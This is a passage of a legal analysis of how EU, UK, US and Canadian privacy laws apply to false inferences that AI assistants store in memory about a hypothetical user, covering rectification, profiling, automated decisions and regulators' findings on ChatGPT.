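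Anna could delete the metformin chat, but one of the assistant's replies in another chat may still contain a sentence saying she has diabetes. That sentence is accurate as a record of what the assistant wrote, but it becomes inaccurate when the memory software uses it for a different purpose, as evidence about her health. The software could avoid part of the problem by not treating the assistant's replies as evidence about the user.

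A provider could also attach a note to the metformin chat saying that the question was about someone else, which the software would read whenever it reread the chat. Or the provider could exclude the chat from memory while leaving it in Anna's history, or keep a general instruction not to infer that she has diabetes. The instruction would apply to all her chats, but the note reveals less about her health and corrects the mistake where it started.

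The GDPR doesn't expressly require any of these measures. But the accuracy principle applies to the new entry as well as the old one, so it would help the provider little to argue that it complied with Anna's request when it deleted the old entry and that the new one is new processing. After her complaint, the provider also knows that this inference is false. If it can easily block the inference and doesn't, it will struggle to show that it took "every reasonable step".

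### What can be done about the weights

If the provider trained a model on Anna's chats, her request may also concern the model's weights. In *Models in the dark*, a paper for the Annual Privacy Forum, Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) reviewed ways to correct or erase personal data in trained models and found that developers can't yet meet many of the GDPR's requirements.

The provider would first have to find out whether the model contains anything about Anna. The provider can't tell from the training data alone, because a model doesn't memorise everything it is trained on and can produce statements that were never in the data. Developers can plant random pieces of text, known as canaries, in the training data and test whether the finished model reveals them. This measures how prone the model is to leaking data in general, but the provider can't use it to answer a request from one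 person.

France's supervisory authority, the CNIL, accepts that a company generally can't identify a particular person in a model today, and may be able to refuse a request for that reason. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that this could become a dangerous loophole. Anna could help her case by giving the provider a prompt that makes the model repeat the diagnosis. She should test it from a new account with memory turned off, because otherwise the diagnosis might come from a stored entry rather than the weights.

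Retraining the model from scratch on corrected data is widely considered the best way to comply with the GDPR, but it is very expensive. Researchers disagree about whether one person can demand it. Some argue that the right to erasure gives a person the legal basis to do so, because only full retraining comes with a proven guarantee. The CNIL thinks companies may in principle refuse because of the cost. The CNIL's view seems more realistic when the request concerns a single question about metformin.

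Machine unlearning changes an existing model so that it no longer reflects certain training data, which takes less computation than retraining the whole model. Exact methods guarantee that the model behaves as if it had never encountered the data. Approximate methods only suppress the data's influence and may leave traces, and there is no standard way to check the result. To correct a statement instead of removing it, a developer can make the model unlearn the old version and then train it on the new one. Unlearning often makes models perform worse, especially as more data is removed. It can also threaten privacy, because an attacker who compares the model before and after unlearning may be able to reconstruct the removed text.

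A provider can also block certain outputs without changing the model's weights. This is quick, but the information stays in the model, and people have found ways around such filters. Graßhoff and colleagues think filters may be suitable only as an emergency measure when everything else would be disproportionate.

These methods are designed for information that came from the training data, so they would do little to correct a fabrication. The model may have produced "User works as a nurse" because people who ask detailed questions about drugs are often nurses. In that case, there is no text about Anna to unlearn. The provider would do better to fix the software that saved the statement without evidence.

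Anna can more easily ask the provider to correct or remove her chats in the data it will use for future training. The ICO considers accuracy less important in training data than in a record that affects someone directly. For example, a wrong address can send a customer's parcel to the wrong place but barely changes a model trained on thousands of addresses. The ICO still doesn't let organisations ignore such requests just because the requests seem less important.

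Correcting one model may not be enough if other companies have built their own versions of it. Graßhoff and colleagues call these later versions "models in the dark", because the people whose data they contain usually don't know they exist. If the provider runs the model only on its own computers, it has to update only that copy. If the provider has given the model to selected companies, Article 19 requires it to tell those companies about Anna's request, unless that is impossible or disproportionate. The CNIL would also have the provider send them an updated version.

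A company that has published a model for anyone to download can hardly trace every copy. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have been downloaded more than a billion times. Article 17(2) of the GDPR requires a company that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps to inform others processing the data that the person has asked for erasure. The GDPR has no equivalent rule for rectification, so Anna would do better to ask for the false statement to be erased than corrected.

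## When profiling and automated-decision rules apply

Anna's assistant may use the sentence "User has type 2 diabetes" for months before she gets it corrected. The GDPR has separate rules for that use. Some apply whenever software evaluates a person, which the regulation calls profiling. Article 22 adds stricter rules for important decisions that software makes on its own. Much of what an assistant does with its memory probably counts as profiling, but little of it falls under Article 22.

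### When keeping a memory is profiling

The Article 29 Working Party divided the definition of profiling in Article 4(4) into three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and its aim is to evaluate something personal about someone. An assistant's memory meets the first two, since software writes the entries and Anna's chats are personal data. The definition covers "any form" of automated processing, so it would still apply if the provider had employees check some of the entries.

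The third element depends on the purpose of the processing. The Working Party thought "evaluate" suggests an assessment or judgement. A shop that sorts its customers by age to produce statistics isn't profiling them, because it draws no conclusion about any individual. The diabetes entry is profiling, because it records a conclusion about Anna's health. The definition names both health and personal preferences, so "User prefers short answers" would also qualify if the assistant had worked this out from her impatient replies.

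It is less clear whether using preferences that a user has stated counts as profiling. If Anna writes that she is vegetarian and the assistant stores this, it hasn't evaluated anything. But the Working Party says that a speeding fine based on one camera reading doesn't involve profiling, while a fine based on tracking someone's driving over time does. Similarly, an assistant that combines Anna's diet, budget and past recipes to predict what she wants for dinner is profiling her, even if she supplied every fact herself. ChatGPT's newer memory summary therefore looks more like profiling than the old list of notes.

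Fabricating "User works as a nurse" still seems to count as profiling, though a provider might argue that it doesn't because the software didn't derive the statement from any data. The software processed Anna's chats in order to describe her, and the definition concerns the aim of the processing, not the quality of the result.

### What profiling requires by itself

The GDPR allows profiling, but the provider must tell users about it and have a legal basis for it. One possible basis is that the processing is necessary for a contract, which the Working Party interpreted narrowly. An online shop needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel, but it doesn't need a profile of their tastes, even if one is mentioned in the small print. An assistant's provider has a better argument than the shop, because users may want the product partly for its memory. That argument would be stronger for remembering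 a user's projects than for guessing at their illnesses.

A provider that relies on consent has to show that users understand exactly what they are agreeing to, which is difficult when nobody can predict what the model will infer. If the provider relies on a legitimate interest, the Working Party would weigh how detailed and comprehensive the profile is, how it affects the person and what safeguards exist. A supermarket's profile of Anna may cover what she eats, while her assistant's may also cover her family, work and money problems. Her ability to delete entries counts in the provider's favour if deletion works.

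If the provider relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis, Anna can object under Article 21 for reasons relating to her own situation. The provider must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. It would probably struggle to show compelling grounds for continuing to guess about her health after she objects. If the profiling is for direct marketing, she doesn't have to give a reason and the provider must stop.

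Custers and Vrabec compared the wording of the GDPR's rights and found that only those in Articles 21 and 22 apply without qualification to both inferred data and profiles. They concluded that the right to rectification covers neither, a narrower reading than the Working Party's. An objection could therefore help Anna if her provider denied that it has to correct inferences, and she wouldn't need to prove that the diabetes entry is false.

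The provider must assess the risks in writing before starting any processing that is likely to be high-risk. Article 35 expressly requires this impact assessment for large-scale use of special category data, which would cover an assistant that remembers health information about millions of users. It also requires one when a company evaluates people systematically and extensively and bases decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on the results. According to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a law firm's summary of the October 2017 draft guidelines, this second requirement applies even if a human takes part in the decision.

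The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss planned AI products with the regulator, so that it can identify serious risks before the products reach the European market. An obvious question about a memory feature would be how often it stores something false.

### Why Article 22 is narrower

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for the person or affect them "similarly significantly". Much of what an assistant does with its memory will not have such effects.

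A legal effect changes someone's rights, for example by denying them a social benefit. A similarly significant effect is harder to define. According to Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*, the Working Party's 2017 draft required the effect to be more than trivial and important enough to deserve attention. The decision must be able to significantly influence a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, as refusing credit for a large purchase would.

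A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software produces, for example by clicking "confirm" on every mortgage refusal. Hunton reports that the Working Party expected a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. A bank employee who considers a credit score along with the rest of a mortgage application is making the decision.

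### How a credit score became a decision

The leading case on Article 22 is the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and it sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some that she considered wrong.

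SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, since it only supplied information and its clients chose whether to sign a contract. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020. She took the authority to court in Wiesbaden, and the court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

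The CJEU held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision, reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that the scoring was profiling, and the effect on OQ was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused loans in almost all cases where a consumer's score was too low.

The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank couldn't because it generally didn't know that logic. Treating the score only as preparation for the bank's decision would make Article 22 easy to circumvent.

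The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person never invokes it. In its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court explained that the prohibition covers scoring when clients give the score "a determining role" in granting credit. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. That court already had serious doubts because the German rule covered the use of a score but not its creation.

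Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, pointed out that the ruling depended heavily on a finding of fact. The score counted as a decision because of how the banks used it. Presumably it would not have counted as one if the banks had treated it as one factor among many.

### When a stored inference plays the same role

Suppose an insurer's software receives "User has type 2 diabetes" from Anna's assistant and rejects her. To know whether the entry played the same role as OQ's score, we would have to compare rejection rates for similar applicants with and without the entry. If the software rejects 95% of those with it and 10% of those without it, the entry largely determines the outcome. If it rejects 95% of both groups, the entry makes no difference, even though nearly everyone who has it is rejected.

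The Court's worry about a gap in protection also applies here. The insurer would see the diagnosis but not the question about metformin that led to it, so only the assistant's provider could tell Anna where the mistake came from.

But a memory entry differs from a credit score in purpose and content. SCHUFA produces scores so that businesses can decide whom to deal with, and a score is close to a verdict on the applicant. The diabetes entry is a statement of fact that the provider stored for other purposes, such as choosing recipes. A court might therefore see the provider as merely a source of information and the insurer's refusal as the only decision. The provider would be in a weaker position if it designed a feature for sharing health profiles with insurers.

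Anna would have the easier case against the insurer. The Article 29 Working Party considered a similar chain, in which a data broker sells a profile to another company. If that company uses the profile to make a solely automated decision with significant effects, it has to comply with Article 22, and the broker may have to as well.

### A recipe or a change of tone

When the assistant gives Anna a week of low-carbohydrate meals, it has arguably made a decision in the broad sense used in *SCHUFA*, and no human at the company took part. But she can ignore the recipes or ask for others, so the effect on her is too small for the rules on automated decisions to apply. The same is true if the assistant uses a gentler tone because it has inferred that she is ill.

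According to WilmerHale's *The Article 29 Working Party Releases Draft Guidelines on Profiling*, processing that hardly affects most people can significantly affect a vulnerable group. For example, a strict diet plan might do real harm to a user with an eating disorder. Even then, it would be hard to argue that a single piece of advice is a decision about the user. Anna would do better to rely on the accuracy principle, which applies however small the effect.

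### Advertising based on chats

An advertisement for sugar substitutes shown next to Anna's metformin question can be chosen from the question alone, without using memory. If the advertisement appears a month later because of the stored diabetes entry, the company is profiling her for marketing, and she has an unconditional right to object.

The Article 29 Working Party described a similar change of purpose in an app that uses people's location to find nearby restaurants. The app also detects when they get home late and uses this to send them pizza advertisements. Its users didn't expect that, so the company may need their consent. People who ask an assistant about a medicine may be just as surprised to see advertising based on the question.

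OpenAI sells advertising in ChatGPT, which businesses can book through a self-serve tool and pay for by the click, according to AI News Daily's *Pennsylvania sues chatbot maker*. Information about chats can also reach advertising and tracking companies by other routes. KREMER LEGAL's *Wer liest bei KI-Chatbots mit?* (2026) summarises an IMDEA Networks Institute study of nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The websites of three passed AI-written summaries of chats to third parties. A summary such as "Managing type 2 diabetes" would reveal the inference even to a recipient who never saw the chat.

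On 1 October 2026, LfD Niedersachsen (2026), the supervisory authority of the German state of Lower Saxony, publicly warned about the data protection risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots. On 17 September, the Regional Court of Cologne had ruled on a case about such advertising in Snapchat, a messaging app for people aged 13 and over. Snapchat includes My AI, a chatbot based on ChatGPT. Before first using it, people had to press "Okay" on a notice that My AI could use what they said to personalise their experience, including advertisements. Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, sued because it thought that the chatbot encouraged people to share personal data, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026).

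Snap, the company behind the app, said the advertising was only contextual and that it processed no sensitive data. It also argued that users who revealed sensitive matters against its advice were forcing the data on the company (Pfitzer, 2026, *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*). But Snap had told the court that it used people's messages to decide whether to show an advertisement and which one.

The court ruled for vzbv on every point. Following the CJEU's *Meta* ruling, it held that Snap's intentions made no difference under Article 9, and noted that My AI invited users to ask "all sorts of questions". Snap's advice not to share sensitive data was on a page that most users would never read. De lege data's *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026) adds that pressing "Okay" did not count as consent, and that Snap couldn't rely on a legitimate interest it hadn't told users about when it collected their data.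 The court also rejected Snap's practice of ticking advertising preferences in advance and presenting them as a way for users to exercise their right to object. In minors' accounts, Snap had preselected alcohol and gambling as advertising topics.

De lege data points out that the problem extends well beyond chatbots. Job applicants mention a disability in a cover letter, customers describe an illness in a contact form, and no company can completely prevent such disclosures. This is a fair concern about receiving the data, but it does little to justify using the data to choose advertisements.

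The Cologne court relied on Articles 6 and 9, so vzbv didn't need to show that any advertisement had a significant effect, which would usually be difficult under Article 22. Mondaq's *Article 29 Working Party publishes guidelines on automated individual decision making* reports that the Working Party thought targeted advertising often has no such effect. It can, depending on how intrusive the profiling is, what the person expects and wants, how the advertisement reaches them, and whether the company is targeting someone vulnerable. The Working Party's example was a person in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for online gambling.

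Oddly, this can make Article 22 less likely to apply when an inference is wrong. If the assistant correctly infers that a user has money problems, gambling advertisements may affect them significantly. If it is wrong, the user may just find the advertisements annoying. However, the Working Party also thought that personalised prices could have a significant effect if they were high enough to keep someone from buying a product or service. Under such pricing, a user wrongly labelled as rich would pay more or go without because of the mistake.

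### An estimated age that restricts an account

Suppose Anna asks for help with school chemistry so that she can explain it to her niece, and the assistant infers that she is under 18. It then blocks some topics and limits her account. This is probably profiling, because the software has evaluated her behaviour to estimate her age. Article 4(4) doesn't include age among its examples, but the list isn't exhaustive.

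The software also made the decision by itself. Whether the effect is significant depends on what the restriction does and how long it lasts. Losing access to violent stories for a day is trivial. An adult who can't get information about contraception, or open an account containing years of work, has a much stronger case that the effect is significant.

Such errors could be common even if the system is fairly accurate. If 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, a system that recognises 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults will restrict 90 minors and 45 adults. A third of the people it restricts will be adults. Those adults could presumably prove their age with an identity document, but they would have to give the provider more personal data to correct its mistake.

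Providers have good reasons to protect children, and the law allows for this. Recital 71 of the GDPR says that automated decisions of this kind "should not concern a child". According to Hunton, the Working Party did not read that as an absolute ban and accepted exceptions such as protecting a child's welfare. An age restriction seems a good candidate for that exception. An adult restricted by mistake should still be able to reach someone who can lift the restriction.

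### Insurers, employers and refusals of service

The effects become more serious if Anna's assistant acts as an agent and fills in applications for her. It might add type 2 diabetes to a health insurance application without her noticing. If the insurer's software then rejects the application, the rejection probably meets all three conditions of Article 22. If an underwriter reads the whole application, asks her about the diagnosis and is free to disregard it, the decision isn't solely automated. Anna may still be refused insurance, but she would then have to rely on other rights.

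The false inference "User works as a nurse" could lead to a similar mistake by an employer's software. If the agent put the job on Anna's CV, the software might reject her for an office post because her experience looks irrelevant. The employer might not realise that the false statement came from an assistant, and could accuse Anna of lying. Recital 71 lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers.

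A company can also refuse to serve someone because of an inference. Recital 71 mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and the amount can be small, as it was in the case of CK's phone contract.

An assistant's own provider might also refuse service. If its software inferred from Anna's questions about metformin that she was planning to misuse medicines and closed her account, it would end her contract. Ending a contract is a legal effect, so she wouldn't need to show how much she depended on the assistant. A temporary block on one question would be harder to challenge.

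### Whether many small effects add up

An assistant could influence Anna a great deal without ever making one important decision about her. It could choose her recipes, suggest which news to read, leave certain jobs out of a list and soften its advice because it has inferred that she is ill. After a thousand such replies, the diabetes entry might have affected her life more than a refused phone contract would. The Article 29 Working Party recognised this kind of harm, warning that profiling can lock people into a category and limit them to the preferences that software suggests.

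Because Article 22 refers to "a decision", it seems to require a court to assess each reply separately, so even a thousand replies would fall outside it if each had a trivial effect. In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU said that the concept can include "a number of acts" that affect a person in many ways. In context, however, this seems to mean that various kinds of act can be decisions, not that a court can add up the effects of several acts.

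Anna could instead argue that the assistant made its decision when it stored "User has type 2 diabetes", and that every later reply is an effect of that decision. In *SCHUFA*, the Court similarly found a decision in the calculation of the score, which came before the bank's refusal. This argument seems better than adding up a thousand decisions because it identifies a single act. But OQ could point to a refused loan, while Anna would have to show how a long series of slightly different answers had affected her. A court is unlikely to accept this without good evidence.

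The ordinary rules on profiling cover gradual influence more easily than the rules on automated decisions do. The legitimate interest test depends partly on how comprehensive a profile is, and an impact assessment should cover the whole memory system rather than individual replies.

### The safeguards that come with Article 22

If Article 22 applies, the company can make the decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the decision uses special category data, such as the diabetes entry, the company needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case. An insurer therefore couldn't justify an automated refusal based on Anna's supposed diabetes just by saying that it had to assess her before offering a contract.

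Where a decision rests on a contract or on consent, the company must at least let her ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. She is also entitled to an explanation of how the software reached the decision. If a national law authorises the decision, the CJEU requires that law to provide similar protection and to oblige the company to use appropriate mathematical or statistical methods, keep the risk of errors low and correct inaccuracies. A diagnosis that a language model inferred from one question would be very unlikely to meet that standard.

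Human intervention will help Anna only if the reviewer can find out where the diagnosis came from. A reviewer who read the metformin chat could quickly see the mistake, but an insurer's employee who sees only "User has type 2 diabetes" would have to decide whether to believe that sentence or Anna.

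## How laws outside the EU treat inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lists inferences among the kinds of personal information that people can ask a company to show them. European courts and regulators had to work out that the GDPR covers inferences, because its definition of personal data doesn't mention them. The CCPA took effect in 2020, and California voters strengthened it later that year. Suppose Anna lives in California, and her assistant has stored the same two false sentences about her diabetes and her job.

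### California's definition of an inference

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, an inference is information, an assumption or a conclusion derived from facts or other data. It counts as personal information if a company draws it from other personal information to "create a profile about a consumer" that reflects things such as their preferences, characteristics and attitudes.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and deputy Susan Duncan Lee split this definition into two conditions in *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022). First, the company must have drawn the inference from information that the statute lists. This condition is easy to meet, because the list includes online activity and even other inferences. Second, the company must use the inference to predict something notable about the person. A shop that works out a customer's nine-digit postal code to deliver a parcel, and then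 deletes the code, does not meet the second condition.

The diabetes entry meets both conditions. The assistant drew it from an online chat, and it describes Anna's health so that the assistant can tailor its replies to her.

The nurse entry is harder to fit into the definition of an inference, because the assistant derived it from nothing. It is personal information either way, because the CCPA's general definition covers any information that describes a particular person, and its list of personal information includes information about jobs as well as inferences.

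### Seeing the entries

The opinion answered a question from Kevin Kiley, a member of the state assembly, about whether people can see the inferences that a company generates itself. One argument against disclosure was that a company creates such inferences rather than collecting them. Bonta and Lee replied that the CCPA gives people the information a company has collected "about" them, not just what it collected from them. It makes no difference where the company got the information behind an inference, so it must disclose what it infers from public records even though it doesn't have to disclose the records.

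Bonta and Lee also note in a footnote that inferences can be especially painful for people whom a company has wrongly labelled as pregnant or addicted to drugs.

Companies don't have to reveal trade secrets, but Bonta and Lee distinguished between an algorithm, which may be secret, and its result for one person. Nobody had shown the attorney general's office a concrete example of an inference that was itself a trade secret. A company that withholds an inference as a trade secret has to prove that it is one, and can't just call it "proprietary information". California's courts don't have to follow the attorney general's opinions, though they usually give them considerable weight.

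The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) allow a company to answer access requests through a page in the user's account, but only if the page "fully discloses" everything the user is entitled to see. A memory summary that leaves out details would not be enough. A company may skip records in its search only if they are hard to search, it keeps them solely for legal or compliance purposes, and it makes no commercial use of them. A hidden summary that shapes an assistant's replies to Anna would fail at least the last two conditions.

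The provider has 45 days to answer, or 90 if it explains the delay. The GDPR usually allows one month. The answer must normally cover the previous twelve months, but Anna can ask for information going back to January 2022.

### Correcting the entries

Anna can ask a company to correct inaccurate information it holds about her. The company has to consider the "totality of the circumstances", including the kind of information, how the company obtained it and what documents support it. The company may refuse if it decides the information is more likely than not accurate.

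Anna's denial is also one of the circumstances, and a provider whose only evidence is one question about metformin should lose, even if it argues that the entry is probably right because most users who ask about the drug have diabetes.

If a company is not the source of the disputed information and has no documents to support it, the person's word may be enough to show that it is wrong. The agency was thinking of companies that buy data from brokers. The rule's wording doesn't cover Anna, because the provider is the source of its own inference. The provider could still accept her word under the general test, and it would be strange to trust a company's own guesses more than data it bought. The company should also ask for less documentation when the information harms the person.

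California law is clearer than EU law about what happens after a correction. The company must ensure that the information "remains corrected". In the California Privacy Protection Agency's example, a company that regularly receives new files from data brokers must stop them from overwriting a correction with the old mistake. An assistant that rereads the metformin chat and stores the diagnosis again would make essentially the same error. The GDPR's accuracy principle probably leads to the same result, but Anna would have to argue that it does.

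If a provider refuses to correct health information, Anna can add a statement of up to 250 words to her record and have the provider pass it on to anyone who receives the disputed information. These rights don't cover the nurse entry, because a job isn't health information.

### Where California protects Anna less

The CCPA imposes no general duty to keep information accurate. A provider's duty to correct an entry about Anna begins when she requests a correction. Under the GDPR, the provider should take reasonable steps to keep the entry accurate even before anyone complains.

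The right to delete is also limited to information that a company collected from the consumer, not everything it holds about her. Anna can have her metformin question deleted, but the wording that helped her see the diabetes entry may prevent her from insisting on its deletion, because the assistant produced that entry itself. In practice this may not matter much, because assistants let users delete memory entries, and a company can delete a disputed entry instead of correcting it if deletion doesn't harm the user.

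California treats health information as sensitive, but a company can use it without an exception like those in the GDPR's Article 9. Anna can tell the company to limit how it uses her sensitive information. The CCPA exempts information from this right if the company doesn't handle it for the purpose of inferring characteristics about someone. An assistant's memory would have trouble qualifying for that exemption, since much of what it does is infer characteristics about its user.

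A company's use of personal information must still be reasonably necessary and proportionate, and fit what people expect. The California Privacy Protection Agency gives the example of a flashlight app, whose users would not expect it to collect their location. Anna might expect her assistant to remember that she likes short answers, but she would be more surprised to learn that it had diagnosed her.

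If the provider ignores these rules, Anna generally can't sue it under the CCPA, which lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. She would have to complain to the agency or the attorney general.

### Information inside a model

Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the CCPA's definition of personal information to cover "abstract digital formats". One example in the amendment is an AI system that can output personal information. California has thus rejected the idea, which Hamburg's supervisory authority defended, that a model can't contain personal information because it stores only numbers.

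The amendment's test is what a system can produce, which is easier to check than what its weights contain. If Anna turned memory off and could still get the model to state that she has diabetes, the provider could hardly deny that the model contains information about her. It is less clear how often the model would have to produce the statement, since a model that says it once in ten thousand attempts may just be guessing.

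The amendment also doesn't tell a provider how to correct a model. The provider could refuse if correction would take disproportionate effort, meaning that the time and resources required would significantly outweigh the foreseeable effect on Anna. Retraining a large model over one question about metformin would probably be disproportionate, but blocking the false statement might not be. The provider would have to explain its refusal in detail, and a company that never set up adequate procedures for handling requests can't claim disproportionate effort.

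### Automated decisions in California from 2027

California's rules on automated decisions are part of the regulations that took effect in January 2026. Companies already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. As in the EU, having an employee approve every result isn't enough to take the technology outside the rules. The reviewer must understand the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

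The decision must also concern lending or certain other financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Insurance is not on the list, and the CCPA generally doesn't apply to information insurers collect for insurance transactions. If an insurer's software rejected Anna because of the diabetes entry, she would have to rely on California's separate insurance law. The list also omits advertising and the closure of an assistant account, so it is narrower than the GDPR's test of legal or similarly significant effects.

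The nurse entry could still lead to a decision that these rules cover. Suppose it ends up on Anna's CV and an employer's software rejects her for an office job. The employer must give notice before using the software and must generally let applicants opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. However, the employer needn't offer an opt-out if the software only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A hiring system might meet these conditions even if one applicant's CV contained a mistake.

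Anna could then ask for an explanation of how the software used her information and what it concluded. This might reveal the false job, but the employer could leave out trade secrets. In the EU, the employer would have to show those secrets to an authority or a court before withholding them from her.

The GDPR prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies, while California allows them but lets people opt out. The opt-out does little for an applicant who doesn't read the notice.

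### Privacy law in the rest of the United States

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) reports that the US still had no comprehensive federal privacy statute in October 2026. Two major bills, in 2022 and 2024, would have given people national privacy rights and overridden many state laws, but Congress passed neither. A future federal law could still replace California's rules with weaker ones.

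About twenty US states have general privacy laws. Most let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of profiling for important decisions. Virginia's right to delete covers data "obtained about" a person, which fits an inference better than California's wording does.

Colorado has specific rules for what it calls sensitive data inferences. Jennifer Dickey, writing for the IAPP, gives the example of deducing someone's religion from phone location data showing a visit to a mosque. The company has to delete such an inference within hours unless the person explicitly consents to its storage. An assistant that stored "User has type 2 diabetes" for weeks without asking Anna would seem to break that rule, even if the statement was true.

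Minnesota's law goes further on decisions. People significantly affected by profiling can question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data used. If the data were wrong, they can have them corrected and the decision reconsidered. This would help Anna if a lender had relied on the nurse entry to refuse her, because correcting her record alone might not reverse the refusal.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970, imposes a much stricter duty of accuracy on consumer reporting agencies, a small group of companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers, employers and others. They must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". When someone disputes an item, the agency must investigate, normally within 30 days, and delete the item if it can't verify it. An agency would have to delete the nurse entry if someone disputed it, because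 there is nothing to verify it with.

An assistant's provider usually isn't a consumer reporting agency, because it keeps memories for its own service. It could become one if it regularly sold profiles to insurers. The law also gives people weaker rights over predictions than over facts. An agency that shows someone their file can leave out risk scores and predictors, though people can get their credit scores separately. This supports Wei and colleagues' complaint that people can correct the facts but not the conclusions. Anna would have the stronger rights over her entries, because both are worded as facts.

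### The UK after the Data (Use and Access) Act

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, so Anna would have much the same rights there to see and correct her entries. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company only has to make a "reasonable and proportionate" search for the data someone requests. This could excuse a provider from searching old logs, but probably not from looking up a summary stored under her account.

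The Act made a larger change to automated decisions. In February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22. A company can now generally make a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement, even if no consent, contract or specific law justifies it. The company still needs an ordinary legal basis, such as a legitimate interest. It must also tell the person about the decision and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

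Stricter rules remain for decisions that rely even partly on special category data. Such decisions generally require explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. An insurer's software therefore could not reject Anna on the basis of the diabetes entry without meeting the stricter test, but an employer's software could reject her because of the nurse entry if the employer provided the safeguards.

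Those safeguards might be enough to fix a simple mistake about Anna's job, if she learns that the mistake influenced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, so that standard may change.

### Canada's findings on ChatGPT

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published their findings on ChatGPT, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, on 6 May 2026. The report covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began in 2023. Most of its reasoning on accuracy concerns answers about people, but much of it would also apply to stored memories.

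OpenAI argued that Canadian privacy laws don't apply to answers that users obtain for personal or domestic purposes. The authorities replied that this exemption protects individuals, not a company running a commercial service. They would presumably give the same reply if a provider argued that what its assistant remembers about Anna is just part of her private life.

OpenAI's own tests suggested that between 20% and 50% of answers were wrong, depending on the model and subject. The company had not tested how accurate the models were about people. It instead cited an outside study in which ChatGPT made things up in only 3% of cases, but the authorities gave this little weight because the study tested summaries of supplied documents. Such a study would be more relevant to an assistant's memory, since memory software also condenses text it receives. It still would not show how well the software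 handles months of chats in which people ask questions for their relatives.

The federal law requires information to be accurate enough for its purpose. The authorities accepted that a wedding speech needs less accuracy than an assessment of a job application, but they objected that users couldn't tell how far to trust an answer. OpenAI's warning appeared in small grey type at the bottom of the page, and answers often had no sources. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly stated that an academic had worked on a research project, and repeated the claim when the investigators asked it to confirm.

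Under this reasoning, warnings and sources matter more than noyb would allow. If an authority applied it to an AI assistant's memory, the provider might have to label its inferences and record their sources, much as the UK's ICO advises.

The federal commissioner found that OpenAI had broken the accuracy rule but considered the complaint "conditionally resolved", meaning the outcome depends on OpenAI maintaining its improvements and keeping its promises. OpenAI had added web search with links to sources and supplied new test results. Its models had averaged only 41% accuracy in an earlier test of questions about people, without web access. In three newer tests, a GPT-5 model had hallucination rates between 0.7% and 3.7%. These tests used different questions and measures, so the figures don't show exactly how much the models improved. They also included questions about notable people, so they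 provide little evidence of how accurate the models are about a private user like Anna.

Quebec's authority made no finding on accuracy. Its law requires information to be accurate when a company uses it to make a decision about someone, and the authority saw no evidence that ChatGPT had used false information in that way. British Columbia's accuracy rule applies if a company is likely to use the information for a decision that affects the person, or to disclose it to another organisation. The province's authority found a breach in cases where either had happened.

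All four authorities also criticized how OpenAI let people see and correct their data. ChatGPT's export tool produced files with names such as "model_comparisons.json", which ordinary users would struggle to open or read. The investigators could not tell whether the files were complete. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, OpenAI promised to make exports easier to understand within six months, and to explain how users can challenge their completeness or accuracy.

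The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted that, for errors in a model, blocking an answer may sometimes be the only practical alternative to correcting it. It reasoned that ChatGPT's answers don't come from "a database of facts that can be easily corrected". A provider could not rely on that reasoning to avoid correcting Anna's saved entries.

### India's duty of accuracy

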